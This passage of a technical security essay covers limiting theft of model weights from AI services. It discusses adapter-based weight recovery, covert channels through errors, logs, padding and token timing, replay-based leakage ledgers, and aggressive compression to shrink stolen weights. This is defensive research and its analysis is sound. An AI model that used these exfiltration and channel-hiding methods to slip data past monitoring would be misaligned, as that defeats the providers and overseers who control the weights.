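The errors are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared difference from the true weights, averaged over the layers. A value of −16 means a typical error of about 0.00000001 per weight. Errors can't be compared across models, but within each row the recovered weights are far closer to the base weights than a tuned model's weights are. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public online marketplace, so the method does not depend on adapters made for the experiment. It needs no training data and never runs the model. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes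 on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks in advance can estimate them by comparing all pairs of merged models, because the difference between two merged models has a rank of at most the sum of their adapters' ranks. This estimate was correct in all of the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried. They also mixed in a model tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was easy to identify because its difference from the others had full rank.

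Horwitz and colleagues were concerned about developers who publish a model with safety training and keep the earlier, unsafe version private. They knew of no defence, but suggested that a different training method might make the attack need too many models to be practical. A provider that wants to protect its weights has a simpler reason to refuse merged exports. Each one in the example would give the customer a full 75-gigabyte copy of the adapted matrices, and the ledger would have to count all of it.

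### Losses, gradients and optimiser state

A training job also returns data at every step. Suppose each step uses 32 examples with 1,000 target tokens each. The log-probabilities of the target tokens, at 32 bits each, come to about 1 million bits per step. After about 4,600 steps, the user has received as many bits in log-probabilities as in the final adapter.

Services that offer remote training differ in what else they send. HPC-AI's *TrainingClient API Reference* shows a sample reply with a log-probability and a loss for each of five tokens, plus the mean loss. According to Baseten's *training client*, an optimiser step returns the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients. The user can also request the most likely alternatives to each target token. The ceilings for one step of the example job are:

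| Output | Format | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| log-probability of each target token | 32 bits | 1.02 million |
| loss of each target token | 32 bits | 1.02 million |
| 20 alternatives per token | 64-bit token number, 32-bit log-probability | 61.4 million |
| mean loss and gradient norm | up to 64 bits each | 128 |
| optimiser state, if exported | two 32-bit numbers per adapter weight | 18.8 billion |

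A gateway can reduce several of these figures without giving the user less information. In HPC-AI's sample, each token's loss is its log-probability with the sign reversed. If the gateway calculates the losses and their mean from the log-probabilities itself, they add zero bits. All five log-probabilities in the sample would fit exactly into bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, so half of each 32-bit field is unused. An honest server needs only 17 of the 64 bits in each alternative's token number. Checking the range of the token numbers lowers the ceiling for 20 alternatives to 31.4 million bits per step.

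Removing the log-probabilities altogether would hinder researchers more. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, a reference page for Tinker, describes how users can train with their own loss function. The function normally runs on the user's computer and takes the log-probabilities as input, so the server has to send them. Tinker also has a version in which the server runs the function, so a provider could return only the total loss. Researchers could still try new training methods, but would lose the token-by-token record they need to find which examples went wrong. The provider would also have to run customers' code close to the protected weights, which is another security risk.

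The same page lists gradients among the results of a training call, but they probably stay on the server. Thinking Machines elsewhere describes the service as accumulating the gradients and using them to update the model, and the documented fields of the reply contain only log-probabilities and metrics. If the reply did contain the adapter's gradients at 16 bits each, every step would return another 4.7 billion bits. Researchers can use the gradient norm to detect when training becomes unstable, and it takes up at most 80 kilobytes over 10,000 steps.

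Optimiser state is the largest item in the table. For every adapter weight, Adam stores a running average of the gradient and another of its square. At 32 bits each, the two averages take up four times as much space as the adapter. Thinking Machines keeps them so that users can resume jobs, but does not let users download them. Researchers lose little, since they can still resume training on the service. Anyone studying the optimiser itself would need the server to calculate summaries.

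### Limits on rank, precision and number

The size of an adapter is proportional to its rank and to the number of bits per weight. For the model with 560 matrices, the options look like this:

| Rank | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Exports to match the base (16 bits / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 MB | 4.6 MB | 4,096 / 16,384 |
| 8 | 147 MB | 37 MB | 512 / 2,048 |
| 32 | 587 MB | 147 MB | 128 / 512 |
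| 128 | 2.3 GB | 587 MB | 32 / 128 |

The last column assumes the thief wants the base matrices at 16 bits per weight. A thief who compresses them first needs fewer exports.

A lower rank limits how much the adapter can change the model, but how much this matters depends on the task. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers. The company sells LoRA training, so this is not independent evidence. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), adapters of rank 16 made Mistral-7B much better at predicting chat on particular topics. With an adapter for the right topic, the researchers compressed the text to 9 percent of its original size, compared with 18 percent without one. A cap at rank 16 would not have affected that study, but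 it could prevent others, such as a comparison of how models learn at different ranks. If the cap applied only to exports, researchers could still train larger adapters and use them on the server.

A precision limit works only if the gateway does the rounding, because a compromised server can put stolen data in every bit that remains. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 removes as many bits as cutting the rank from 32 to 8, and it keeps all 32 of the adapter's directions. The rounded weights are less accurate, though, and researchers may no longer see the difference between two similar adapters. Before releasing a rounded adapter, the provider can run it on the server to check whether it still behaves like the original.

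Smaller files don't help if users can download any number of them. Suppose a provider caps total exports at 1 percent of the 75 gigabytes in the base matrices. That allows one adapter of rank 32 at 16 bits, or 20 adapters of rank 8 at 4 bits, for all customers together and for as long as the weights need protection. Rinberg and colleagues justify capping the total on the grounds that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, whatever the method of attack.

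Such a cap would most affect researchers who study how a model changes during training. Exporting 100 checkpoints from a single run at rank 32 and 16 bits releases 59 gigabytes, over three-quarters the size of the base model. Under the 1 percent limit, a researcher would have to choose one checkpoint or do most of the analysis on the server. Tinker's download links expire and users can request new ones, but repeated downloads add nothing to the ledger if a trusted gateway serves them from a stored copy.

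The gateway can't check an adapter's rank or round its numbers if the file arrives already encrypted. Thinking Machines lets Tinker users encrypt an export so that only the holders of up to ten chosen keys can read it. This protects the customer's work and gives away nothing when the base model is public. With protected weights, the gateway would have to inspect the file first and then encrypt it itself.

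### Delayed, reviewed and replayed exports

Thinking Machines has offered one model under terms close to those a protected base would need. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model whose weights were initially closed. Customers could fine-tune it and sample from the result on Tinker from the first day, but they could download their checkpoints only after the company released the base weights, which it planned to do a week later, following external safety tests. Tinker allows immediate downloads for its open-weight models.

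Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives the reasons for releasing models in stages. Nobody can take weights back once they are public, so the company proposes monitored access and hosted fine-tuning as intermediate steps while it gathers evidence about misuse. Although the company is concerned with misuse of the finished model and doesn't present the delay as a defence against theft, the delay also solves the export problem for a model that will soon be public, because the base is no longer secret by the time an adapter leaves. The drawback is that researchers can't run the tuned model on their own machines or inspect the adapter for a week or so.

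If the base model must stay secret, delaying an adapter's export gives the provider time to review the file and look for signs of a break-in before anything leaves, though it doesn't reduce the number of bits in the file. A reviewer can confirm that the file has the permitted shape and that the adapter performs the task it was trained for, but an adapter can pass both checks and still contain stolen data.

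Rerunning the job on a trusted server provides much stronger evidence. The gateway would have to log the training examples, the settings, the random seeds and the order of the commands. But rounding errors make both training and inference hard to repeat exactly. If the verifier had to accept two values for each of the adapter's 294 million numbers, the attacker could send 294 million bits, or 37 megabytes, per export, which is a sixteenth of the original ceiling.

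The true figure could be higher. Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so small differences can grow over thousands of steps. Early differences don't spread this way when a verifier replays text, so the low ceilings measured for text don't apply to adapters.

The provider can avoid setting a tolerance by releasing the trusted server's version of the adapter and discarding the other. The compromised trainer then has no control over the file, which contains only the information that honest training puts there. The second run roughly doubles the computation for each exported job, but jobs whose adapters stay on the service don't need one. The provider also has to keep the customer's training data until the rerun is complete, which may rule out research with medical records or other confidential material. The user may get a slightly different adapter from the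 one they tested, so they should repeat their final measurements on the released version.

### Keeping adapters on the server

A provider that never releases the adapter avoids sending out 4.7 billion bits per export, and users can still train and use their models. Thinking Machines' Tinker already supports most of what this requires. Customers can sample from a saved adapter, continue training it, and publish it for other users of the service to load. Another research group can then repeat an experiment on the same tuned model without anyone downloading a file.

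Many users would lose little, because an adapter for a secret base is useless on their own computers. Researchers who study the adapter itself would lose more. They may want to know which layers changed most, or whether two training methods changed the model in the same direction. The server could answer many of these questions with short summaries. Giving the size of the change in each of the 560 matrices as a 16-bit number takes 560 × 16 = 8,960 bits. The 32 singular values of BA for each matrix, which show how strongly the adapter acts in each of its directions, take 286,720 bits, or 1/16,384 of the full file. But researchers can request only the summaries that the provider has thought to offer, and a new method of analysis often requires the raw numbers.

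Server-side adapters also depend on the provider's continued support. Thinking Machines lets users store a checkpoint without an expiry date, but a stored adapter is useless once the provider retires its base model. An exported copy would at least preserve the record of what training changed.

Even without exports, fine-tuning gives an outside querier influence over the model's internal calculations that prompts alone do not. For example, someone could train an adapter that makes the model's answers depend more strongly on a particular inner layer. The returned text and scores still have the same maximum number of bits, so the ledger's ceiling holds. However, each reply could reveal more about the weights than an ordinary answer would, so the provider should not assume that a tuned model leaks as little in practice as the original.

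## Error messages, timing and other small channels

A provider that keeps adapters on the server and replays every text reply has closed the widest channels. A compromised server can still send information through smaller ones, such as occasional error messages, token counts and delays of a few hundred milliseconds. The ledger's total is an upper bound on what the server can send only if it includes all of these channels.

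The service from the earlier examples sends 500 million replies of 500 tokens a day. At the measured replay ceiling of 0.083 bits per token, each reply carries at most about 42 bits, so a terabyte takes at least 385 days to leave. If an uncounted length field and error code carry another 20 bits per reply, the true minimum is 260 days. If an uncounted field has no maximum size, the ledger can't guarantee any minimum. A server that can attach a 1-megabyte error message to each reply can send a terabyte in a million replies, or 0.2 percent of a day's traffic.

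### Error messages

An interface with a fixed list of 256 error codes reveals at most 8 bits when a request fails. Free text carries 8 bits per byte, so a 1,000-byte message can carry 8,000 bits. A *stack trace*, the list of function calls under way when a program crashed, can be much longer. In a machine-learning program, it may include values from *tensors*, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights and the model's intermediate results. A 10-kilobyte trace can carry 80,000 bits, almost five times as many as 1,000 arbitrary tokens. Even an honest server could print real weights this way if an outside querier found an input that crashed the program when the trace would include them.

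To fix this, the gateway should send the user a code from the fixed list and keep the full message inside. The gateway can produce many codes without consulting the server, because whether a prompt is too long or a quota is exhausted depends only on what the user has sent. Those codes add nothing to the ledger. Failures inside the server do count, but they add very little if the error replaces the reply instead of accompanying it, because the numbers of possible errors and replies are then added rather than multiplied. A request that can return one of 2²⁰ acceptable texts or one of 256 errors has 2²⁰ + 256 possible outcomes, or 20.0004 bits.

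Fixed codes make debugging harder. Suppose a fine-tuning job stops at step 4,120 because one training example is empty. The full message would identify the example, but with only a code for "invalid training data", the researcher would have to search thousands of them. The gateway could add the step number, up to 16,384 (14 bits), and the example's position in its batch of 32 (5 bits). With the 8-bit code, the error would then take 27 bits, and the researcher could go straight to the empty example.

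No short list covers every failure, though. If numbers overflow inside the model, the researcher may need to know which layer failed and how the values grew. For developers' own tools, Rinberg and colleagues recommend turning off raw traces, reviewing features that show a model's internals, and logging the use of special debugging functions. A provider could treat researchers' jobs similarly and have staff read the log and pass on the relevant lines. Researchers could also rerun the failed job on a public model, using the same software on machines that hold no protected weights. Every message could then go out in full, although some faults would not recur on a different model.

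### Lengths, counts, logs and plots

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, a study of model services that many customers share, point out that a customer also observes headers, rejections and the bill. Researchers who train models may see dashboards, job logs and plots as well. Each item needs a maximum size:

| Item | Bits if the server writes it | Restricted form | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
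| reply length, 1 to 4,096 tokens | 12 | gateway counts the tokens it forwards | 0 beyond the text |
| hidden reasoning tokens, 1 to 65,536 | 16 | rounded up to a multiple of 1,024 | 6 |
| usage dashboard | 8 per byte | gateway adds up counts already released | 0 |
| job log of 1 megabyte | 8 million | 1,000 entries from a list of 256 | 8,000 |
| plot of 1,000 × 600 pixels in full colour | 14.4 million | 500 points of 16 bits each | 8,000 |

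A number, such as the mean training loss, adds no information if the gateway can calculate it from data the user already has. The user's own computer can draw the loss plot. A chart of the server's memory use contains new information, so it needs its own entry.

A ledger that counts the text as arbitrary tokens already covers reply length. Under replay, however, a compromised server could stop a reply early, blame a fault, and send up to 12 bits through the choice of stopping point. The gateway can prevent this by holding the text until it is complete and returning only an error code if the server fails partway through. The verifier then checks that an honest run would have ended at the same token.

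Most of these restrictions inconvenience users only slightly. Rounding the count of reasoning tokens (those the model writes before its answer, which the service may hide) makes a bill wrong by at most 1,023 tokens per reply. Restricting the job log is a greater inconvenience, because researchers see only the kinds of event that the provider anticipated.

### Delivery times

If a user can distinguish k delivery times, the timing of a reply adds log₂ k bits. On a service that answers within 60 seconds, a user with a millisecond clock can distinguish 60,000 delivery times, so the timing adds 15.9 bits.

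Streaming lets timing carry far more data, because every token has its own arrival time. If the user can distinguish ten different delays before each token, the delays in a 500-token reply can carry 1,661 bits, 40 times as much as the words can carry under replay. A compromised server could send a terabyte in under ten days while every token passed the replay check. Rinberg and colleagues assume that no such channel exists when they prove their limits, and they mention in an appendix that an attacker inside the data centre could encode a message in delays.

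A nearby user could plausibly distinguish ten different delays per token. At 50 tokens per second, the delays would be 2 milliseconds apart. In Sun and Xiao's tests, replies that the server released together reached a client on another machine within 0.7 milliseconds of each other in 99 percent of cases. The spread grew to about 1 millisecond behind an encrypting proxy. A longer internet route would blur the delays more, so the attacker would have to use fewer of them, spaced further apart.

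The simplest defence is for the gateway to hold each finished reply until the next permitted delivery time. If replies are equally likely to finish at any moment, the options look like this:

| Delivery times | Number | Bits per reply | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| every millisecond | 60,000 | 15.9 | almost none |
| every second | 60 | 5.9 | 0.5 seconds on average |
| every 5 seconds | 12 | 3.6 | 2.5 seconds on average |
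| after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds | 7 | 2.8 | at most doubles any wait over 1 second |
| always after 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | up to 60 seconds |

Adding random delays leaks no less than using fixed time slots with the same average delay. Suppose a reply can finish at any time within T seconds and the gateway adds a delay drawn evenly from 0 to D seconds. Each arrival time has a probability density of at most 1/D, and arrivals are spread over T + D seconds. The sum in the transcript bound is therefore (T + D)/D, which gives log₂(1 + T/D) bits. For T = 60 and D = 5, that is 3.7 bits, compared with 3.6 bits for fixed five-second slots. The average delay is 2.5 seconds in both cases.

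Holding each reply until it is complete rules out streaming, but the gateway can deliver tokens in batches instead. With 50 tokens per batch, a 500-token reply has ten arrival times. Each can vary over a whole second, so the server can use perhaps 500 distinguishable delays per batch. That is about 9 bits per batch, or only 90 bits for the whole reply. The user sees the text appear in one-second jumps.

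Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, described a program that delays a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. The program predicts when each output should appear and holds it until then, so the timing reveals something only when an output is later than predicted. The operator can choose any limit, but a stricter one slows the system more. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended the method to systems that answer many clients and let the predictions depend on any public information.

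For a language model, the gateway might release one token every 20 milliseconds and switch to a slower schedule whenever the server misses a deadline. A 500-token reply with at most one miss has 501 possible timing patterns, since the miss can come before any of the tokens or not at all. The timing can therefore carry 9 bits instead of 1,661, and each further miss allowed adds at most another 9. Users have to wait for the scheduled release even when the server produces tokens faster.

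Sun and Xiao point out that a bound on the total number of leaked bits doesn't protect any particular bit. This is a serious weakness if the secret is whether a customer sent a certain document. It matters much less for weights, since a thief needs a very large number of bits.

The device that enforces the schedule also needs an accurate clock. Sun and Xiao had a graphics processor release its results at fixed deadlines. Even in a test where no result was late, an observer could partly tell whether the processor had been idle beforehand, because the release timer overshot its deadlines by an amount that varied with idle time, by about 10 microseconds on average. The gateway should therefore run on a separate machine and time the releases itself. This would be necessary even with better operating systems. A well-designed kernel can provably eliminate storage channels, but Cock, Ge and colleagues,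 who recorded 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on a formally verified operating-system kernel, considered timing channels beyond the reach of formal analysis.

### Leaks that expose users

Most published measurements of timing in language-model services concern users' data. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied an eavesdropper who can see the size and timing of encrypted messages but can't read them. They trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among 11,716 unrelated questions, and tested 28 models. For 17 of the models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The projection extrapolates from a test set in which target questions were far more common. Message sizes revealed more than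 timing did.

Batching tokens, padding messages to random lengths and injecting fake messages each reduced the classifiers' score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on a model that was especially hard to protect. Fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding a string of random length to each streamed token. If a compromised server chose that string, it could use it to send out stolen weights. Sixteen characters from an alphabet of 64 would carry 96 bits, almost six times as many as the token. The gateway should therefore generate the padding, after the reply has left the server.

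Sun and Xiao studied a leak between customers. Many services store the calculations for recent prompts in a *cache*, so that a new prompt with the same beginning takes less time. An attacker can send a suspected text and tell from the delay whether another customer has recently used it. Delaying the matching request is not enough to hide this, because the saved time also moves up every request queued behind it. The attacker can therefore surround the suspected text with harmless requests and time those instead. On one server handling replayed production traffic at up to half its capacity, a single attempt almost always gave the right answer for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to hide the difference on an idle server. Separate caches for each customer close the channel but, according to *Mirage* (2026), penalise harmless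 requests that share common templates.

This leak reveals a customer's text and nothing about the weights. But it shows that one event inside the server can affect the timing of many replies, so a ledger has to count the timing of every reply, even if its content is harmless.

Timing channels between programs on the same machine can bypass the gateway. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that signals to another on a different graphics processor by varying how heavily it uses the computer's main memory. The channel carries tens of bits per second, even between programs that belong to different users. At that rate an attacker could steal an encryption key within seconds, but the channel is far too slow for a terabyte of weights. Rinberg and colleagues advise keeping sensitive jobs on separate machines.

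Some covert channels do target weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) presents an attack in which a small malicious circuit in a wireless device that runs a model hides the model's parameters in the device's ordinary transmissions. The attacker must have tampered with the hardware, so the attack is more like compromising a server than querying a model from outside.

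### People who check what leaves

Secure research environments for health data already use human review. Approved researchers analyse personal records on a protected server and may usually export only aggregate results, such as tables and graphs. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a system in which the researcher first declares that the files contain no identifiable information. A project controller then reviews them and approves their release, and the system archives a copy of every exported file.

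Not every environment enforces its rules. *The challenges of replication* compares two English environments. At NHS England, an independent team checks outputs. In the Greater Manchester Care Record, another analyst had to check results before export, but at the time of the studies no technical mechanism prevented a researcher from skipping this check.

Reviewers also struggle with files that people can't read. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 operators for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* and found mature processes for classical statistics. For trained models, *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that operators relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate, and warns that a model isn't safe just because a checker finds nothing wrong. *Identifying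 patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* gives three examples of how patients' records can leave by accident, two inside saved data or model files and one in a plain-text report. Neither the size nor the format of a file reliably indicated the risk.

Those reviewers mainly look for honest mistakes. A compromised server could hide data in the order of a log's entries or the last digits of its measurements, and a reviewer would have no reason to object. A reviewed log must therefore count at its full size in the ledger. Review still limits the rate, because people read slowly. Someone who approves 50 ten-kilobyte logs a day releases at most 4 million bits daily, so releasing a terabyte would take about 5,500 years.

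A reviewer can reduce the bit count by sending an explanation from a prepared list instead of forwarding the log. If none fits, the provider can write a new one, which the gateway can send automatically the next time a job fails the same way.

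## How many bits a useful copy takes

The times given so far for copying a terabyte assume that the attacker wants the exact file, but a slightly wrong copy may work nearly as well and take far fewer bits. The *effective size* of a model is the number of bits an attacker needs for a usable copy. The provider should compare the leakage ledger with this figure to judge whether a leak is slow enough.

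### Rough copies and expensive repairs

*Lossy compression* shrinks a file by discarding detail, as a JPEG does with a photograph. Providers often compress their own weights, storing each one in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model runs faster. They rarely go much further, because the server has to unpack the weights quickly for every token and customers expect good answers. A thief has to unpack the weights only once and can then spend days retraining the damaged copy.

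*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a compression method designed for this situation. It divides each weight matrix into small groups and replaces each group with the most similar entry in a *codebook*, a list of typical groups. If a group contains the weights 0.9 and −0.2 and the nearest entry is (1.0, 0.0), the method stores only that entry's number. It then compresses the remaining error, (−0.1, −0.2), in the same way, for up to four rounds. With groups of eight weights and 256 entries per codebook, each round takes 8 bits per group, or 1 bit per weight. The codebook takes about 33,000 bits, which is negligible for a matrix of 67 million weights.

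To repair the model, the researchers rebuilt the weights and retrained them on public text and then on example dialogues. They compared the results with AQLM, a leading compression method for models that must run efficiently. The scores are percentages on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing gives about 25:

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Brown and colleagues' method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
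| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but reducing 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The retraining that repaired the model used 1 billion tokens, about 1/7,000 of the text on which Qwen2 was originally trained. If the same fraction were enough for GPT-4, whose training cost RAND estimated at $78 million, the repair would cost about $11,000. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 after the same retraining, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than the retraining.

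The test score understates the damage, however. The compressed model's perplexity on web text rose from 27 to 40, which means it became considerably worse at predicting ordinary writing.

The 7-billion-parameter model did worse. Even at 3 bits per weight it lost 5 points, and the new method had no advantage over AQLM. But the researchers retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, about a hundredth as many per parameter as the smaller one, so we can't tell from this experiment whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more retraining.

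### From small models to frontier models

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. For Llama-3-70B, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights stayed very small even at 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. They did not run the compressed model, so they don't know whether it could still answer questions.

There are reasons to doubt that 0.1 bits per weight could produce a useful copy. If the weights were independent draws from a normal distribution, then b bits per weight would leave an error of at least 2^(−2b) of their variance, whatever the method. At 1.15 bits that is 20 percent, which retraining can apparently repair. At 0.1 bits it is 87 percent, hardly better than replacing every weight with zero. Real weights have some structure, so a good method can beat these figures, but it would have to find a great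 deal of structure to produce a useful copy at 0.1 bits. Brown and colleagues also don't scale their error measure to the size of the weights. Larger models tend to have smaller weights, which makes the error look smaller even if the copy is no better.

The results for small models also leave out much of what makes a frontier model valuable. MMLU tests knowledge with single questions, whereas the most capable models can carry out tasks with hundreds of steps, where small losses of reliability add up. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 500 steps without a mistake 61 percent of the time, but at 99.5 percent per step that falls to 8 percent. Retraining on public text may not restore abilities that the developer trained with private data. However, a thief could improve on these results by using a better compression method or retraining for longer.

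For a model with 500 billion parameters, the possible effective sizes are far apart. The last column assumes that an attacker uses every reply of the example service, at the measured replay ceiling of 0.083 bits per token:

| Bits per weight | Evidence that the copy is useful | Effective size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | exact copy | 1 terabyte | 385 days |
| 3.01 | 7B model lost 5 points | 188 gigabytes | 72 days |
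| 1.15 | 1.5B model lost 1.6 points | 72 gigabytes | 28 days |
| 0.1 | weight error only | 6 gigabytes | 2.4 days |

A provider could reasonably plan for about 1 bit per weight and treat 0.1 as a warning that the figure may fall. Compression experiments can only show that a useful copy takes at most a certain number of bits. Making a working copy that fits in 72 gigabytes, for example, doesn't rule out a smaller one.

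Developers can try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each matrix, because correlated rows are easier to compress. This made the compressed copy only 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add one to three days to the 28 in the table.

### A formula for the time to theft

Brown and colleagues estimate the time to steal a model by dividing its compressed size by the amount of hidden data that the attacker can receive each day:

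T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

- T is the time in days.
- M is the model's original size in bits.
- c is the compressed size divided by the original size.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker controls.
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

A smaller c means stronger compression, so 32-fold compression is c = 1/32 in this formula, not 32.

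Their example is a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. With 32-fold compression, the attacker has to move 9 × 10¹¹ bits at 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, which takes 188 days. Without compression it would take 6,000 days, or over 16 years.

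They also assume the defender has a 0.1 percent chance each day of detecting the attack. The attacker's chance of finishing undetected in T days is then 0.999^T, which is 83 percent with compression and 0.2 percent without it. At c = 1/32, though, each weight has only half a bit, and even the smaller test model lost 8 points at 0.58 bits. With 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take 431 days and have a 65 percent chance of going undetected.

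The type of output matters even more than compression:

| Daily output per user | Full file | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Allowing one image a day shortens the time needed to steal the weights more than compressing them 32-fold does. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from the systems that send finished images and sound to users, so that those servers need to send out only text.

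Replay would lower s, the share of the text that can carry hidden data, from 10 percent to 0.26 percent, because it would cap hidden data at 0.083 bits per token of about 32 bits. The text-only theft would then take almost 20 years, even with 32-fold compression.

The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, however active the attacker is, so doubling the number of accounts halves the time at no extra risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the compromised server, which a defender might notice.

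### Incomplete copies

In the same model, an attack fails if the defender stops it before the copy is complete, because part of the weights is assumed to be worth far less than the whole set. This assumption is reasonable if the thief copies the file from beginning to end. Every token passes through all the layers in order, so the first half of the layers can't produce text alone. The last layer, which outsiders have recovered through queries, is even further from a working model.

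But because the compression method works in rounds, a thief could send the rough version of every layer first and the corrections afterwards. If the defender cut off the leak halfway through, the thief would have a crude copy of the whole model instead of an exact copy of half. Qwen2-7B scored 48.5 at 1.5 bits and 65.5 at 3 bits, which suggests how much the corrections might improve the copy, although the two versions were compressed separately. A thief may therefore have something useful even if the defender stops the leak at 50 percent of the expected size.

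A provider can try to make pieces stolen at different times incompatible. In one part of the attention calculation, as in an adapter, only the product of two weight matrices affects the result, so the provider can change both matrices while keeping their product the same. Buck Shlegeris proposed doing this at regular intervals, so that a piece stolen on Monday would not fit one stolen on Tuesday. Brown and colleagues found that the attacker can use the unchanged product to bring the pieces into much the same form. They then inserted one such layer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a smaller model and made it work again after a few dozen training steps. Doing this for all layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still increase the work needed for repair.

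Watermarks could help trace a leak. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer, long enough to record the time and location of the copy, and could still read it perfectly after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test deliberate removal, and the thief in their own study retrained on as many as a billion tokens.

### Old models and small secrets

A stolen model loses value as better ones appear. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's imitation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If a model's value halves every six months, a copy that takes 385 days to steal is worth 23 percent of the original value when it is complete, while a compressed copy that takes 28 days is worth 90 percent.

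Older models still attract people who want to avoid safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. Someone with stolen weights doesn't face the provider's safeguards. A provider should therefore keep a retired model's ledger open for as long as the model could do harm or newer models share many of its weights.

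Small secrets such as encryption keys, which replay can't protect, can also get out under any limit on bulk data. A cap that lets out 1 percent of a terabyte allows 80 billion bits, enough for 312 million keys of 256 bits. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Providers have to replace such secrets often and keep them away from servers that hold the weights.

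### Imitation copies no weights

In distillation, the new model, called the *student*, learns only from the stronger model's replies. If those replies include the stronger model's reasoning, the student also learns how to break problems into steps.

A bound on weight leakage doesn't prevent distillation. Fixed-seed replay limits what a compromised server can add to an honest reply, but a student model learns from the honest replies themselves, which all pass the check.

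Anthropic's September account shows how much text such campaigns can collect. It attributes the following to five Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
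| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be 0.6 percent of the example service's 500 million daily replies. If all 151 million replies had 500 tokens each, a ledger based on replay would record 6.3 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, about 1 percent of the 72 gigabytes in a compressed copy of the example model.

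These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' replies. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the students learned. Most of Zhipu's requests, for example, were meant to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

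In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) spent under $300 to copy much of the ability of two commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search engines. On a standard set of search tests, their larger student model scored 46.7 against 52.5 for OpenAI's model, and 47.1 against 52.8 for the model of Cohere, another AI company. But at 32 bits per number, the 8.7 million lists in the full OpenAI training set come to about 107 gigabytes. A cap on output might therefore hinder this kind of imitation more than the kind that uses text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues found that even ten yes/no answers from a stronger model can help a weaker one with a problem.

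### Recognising extraction traffic

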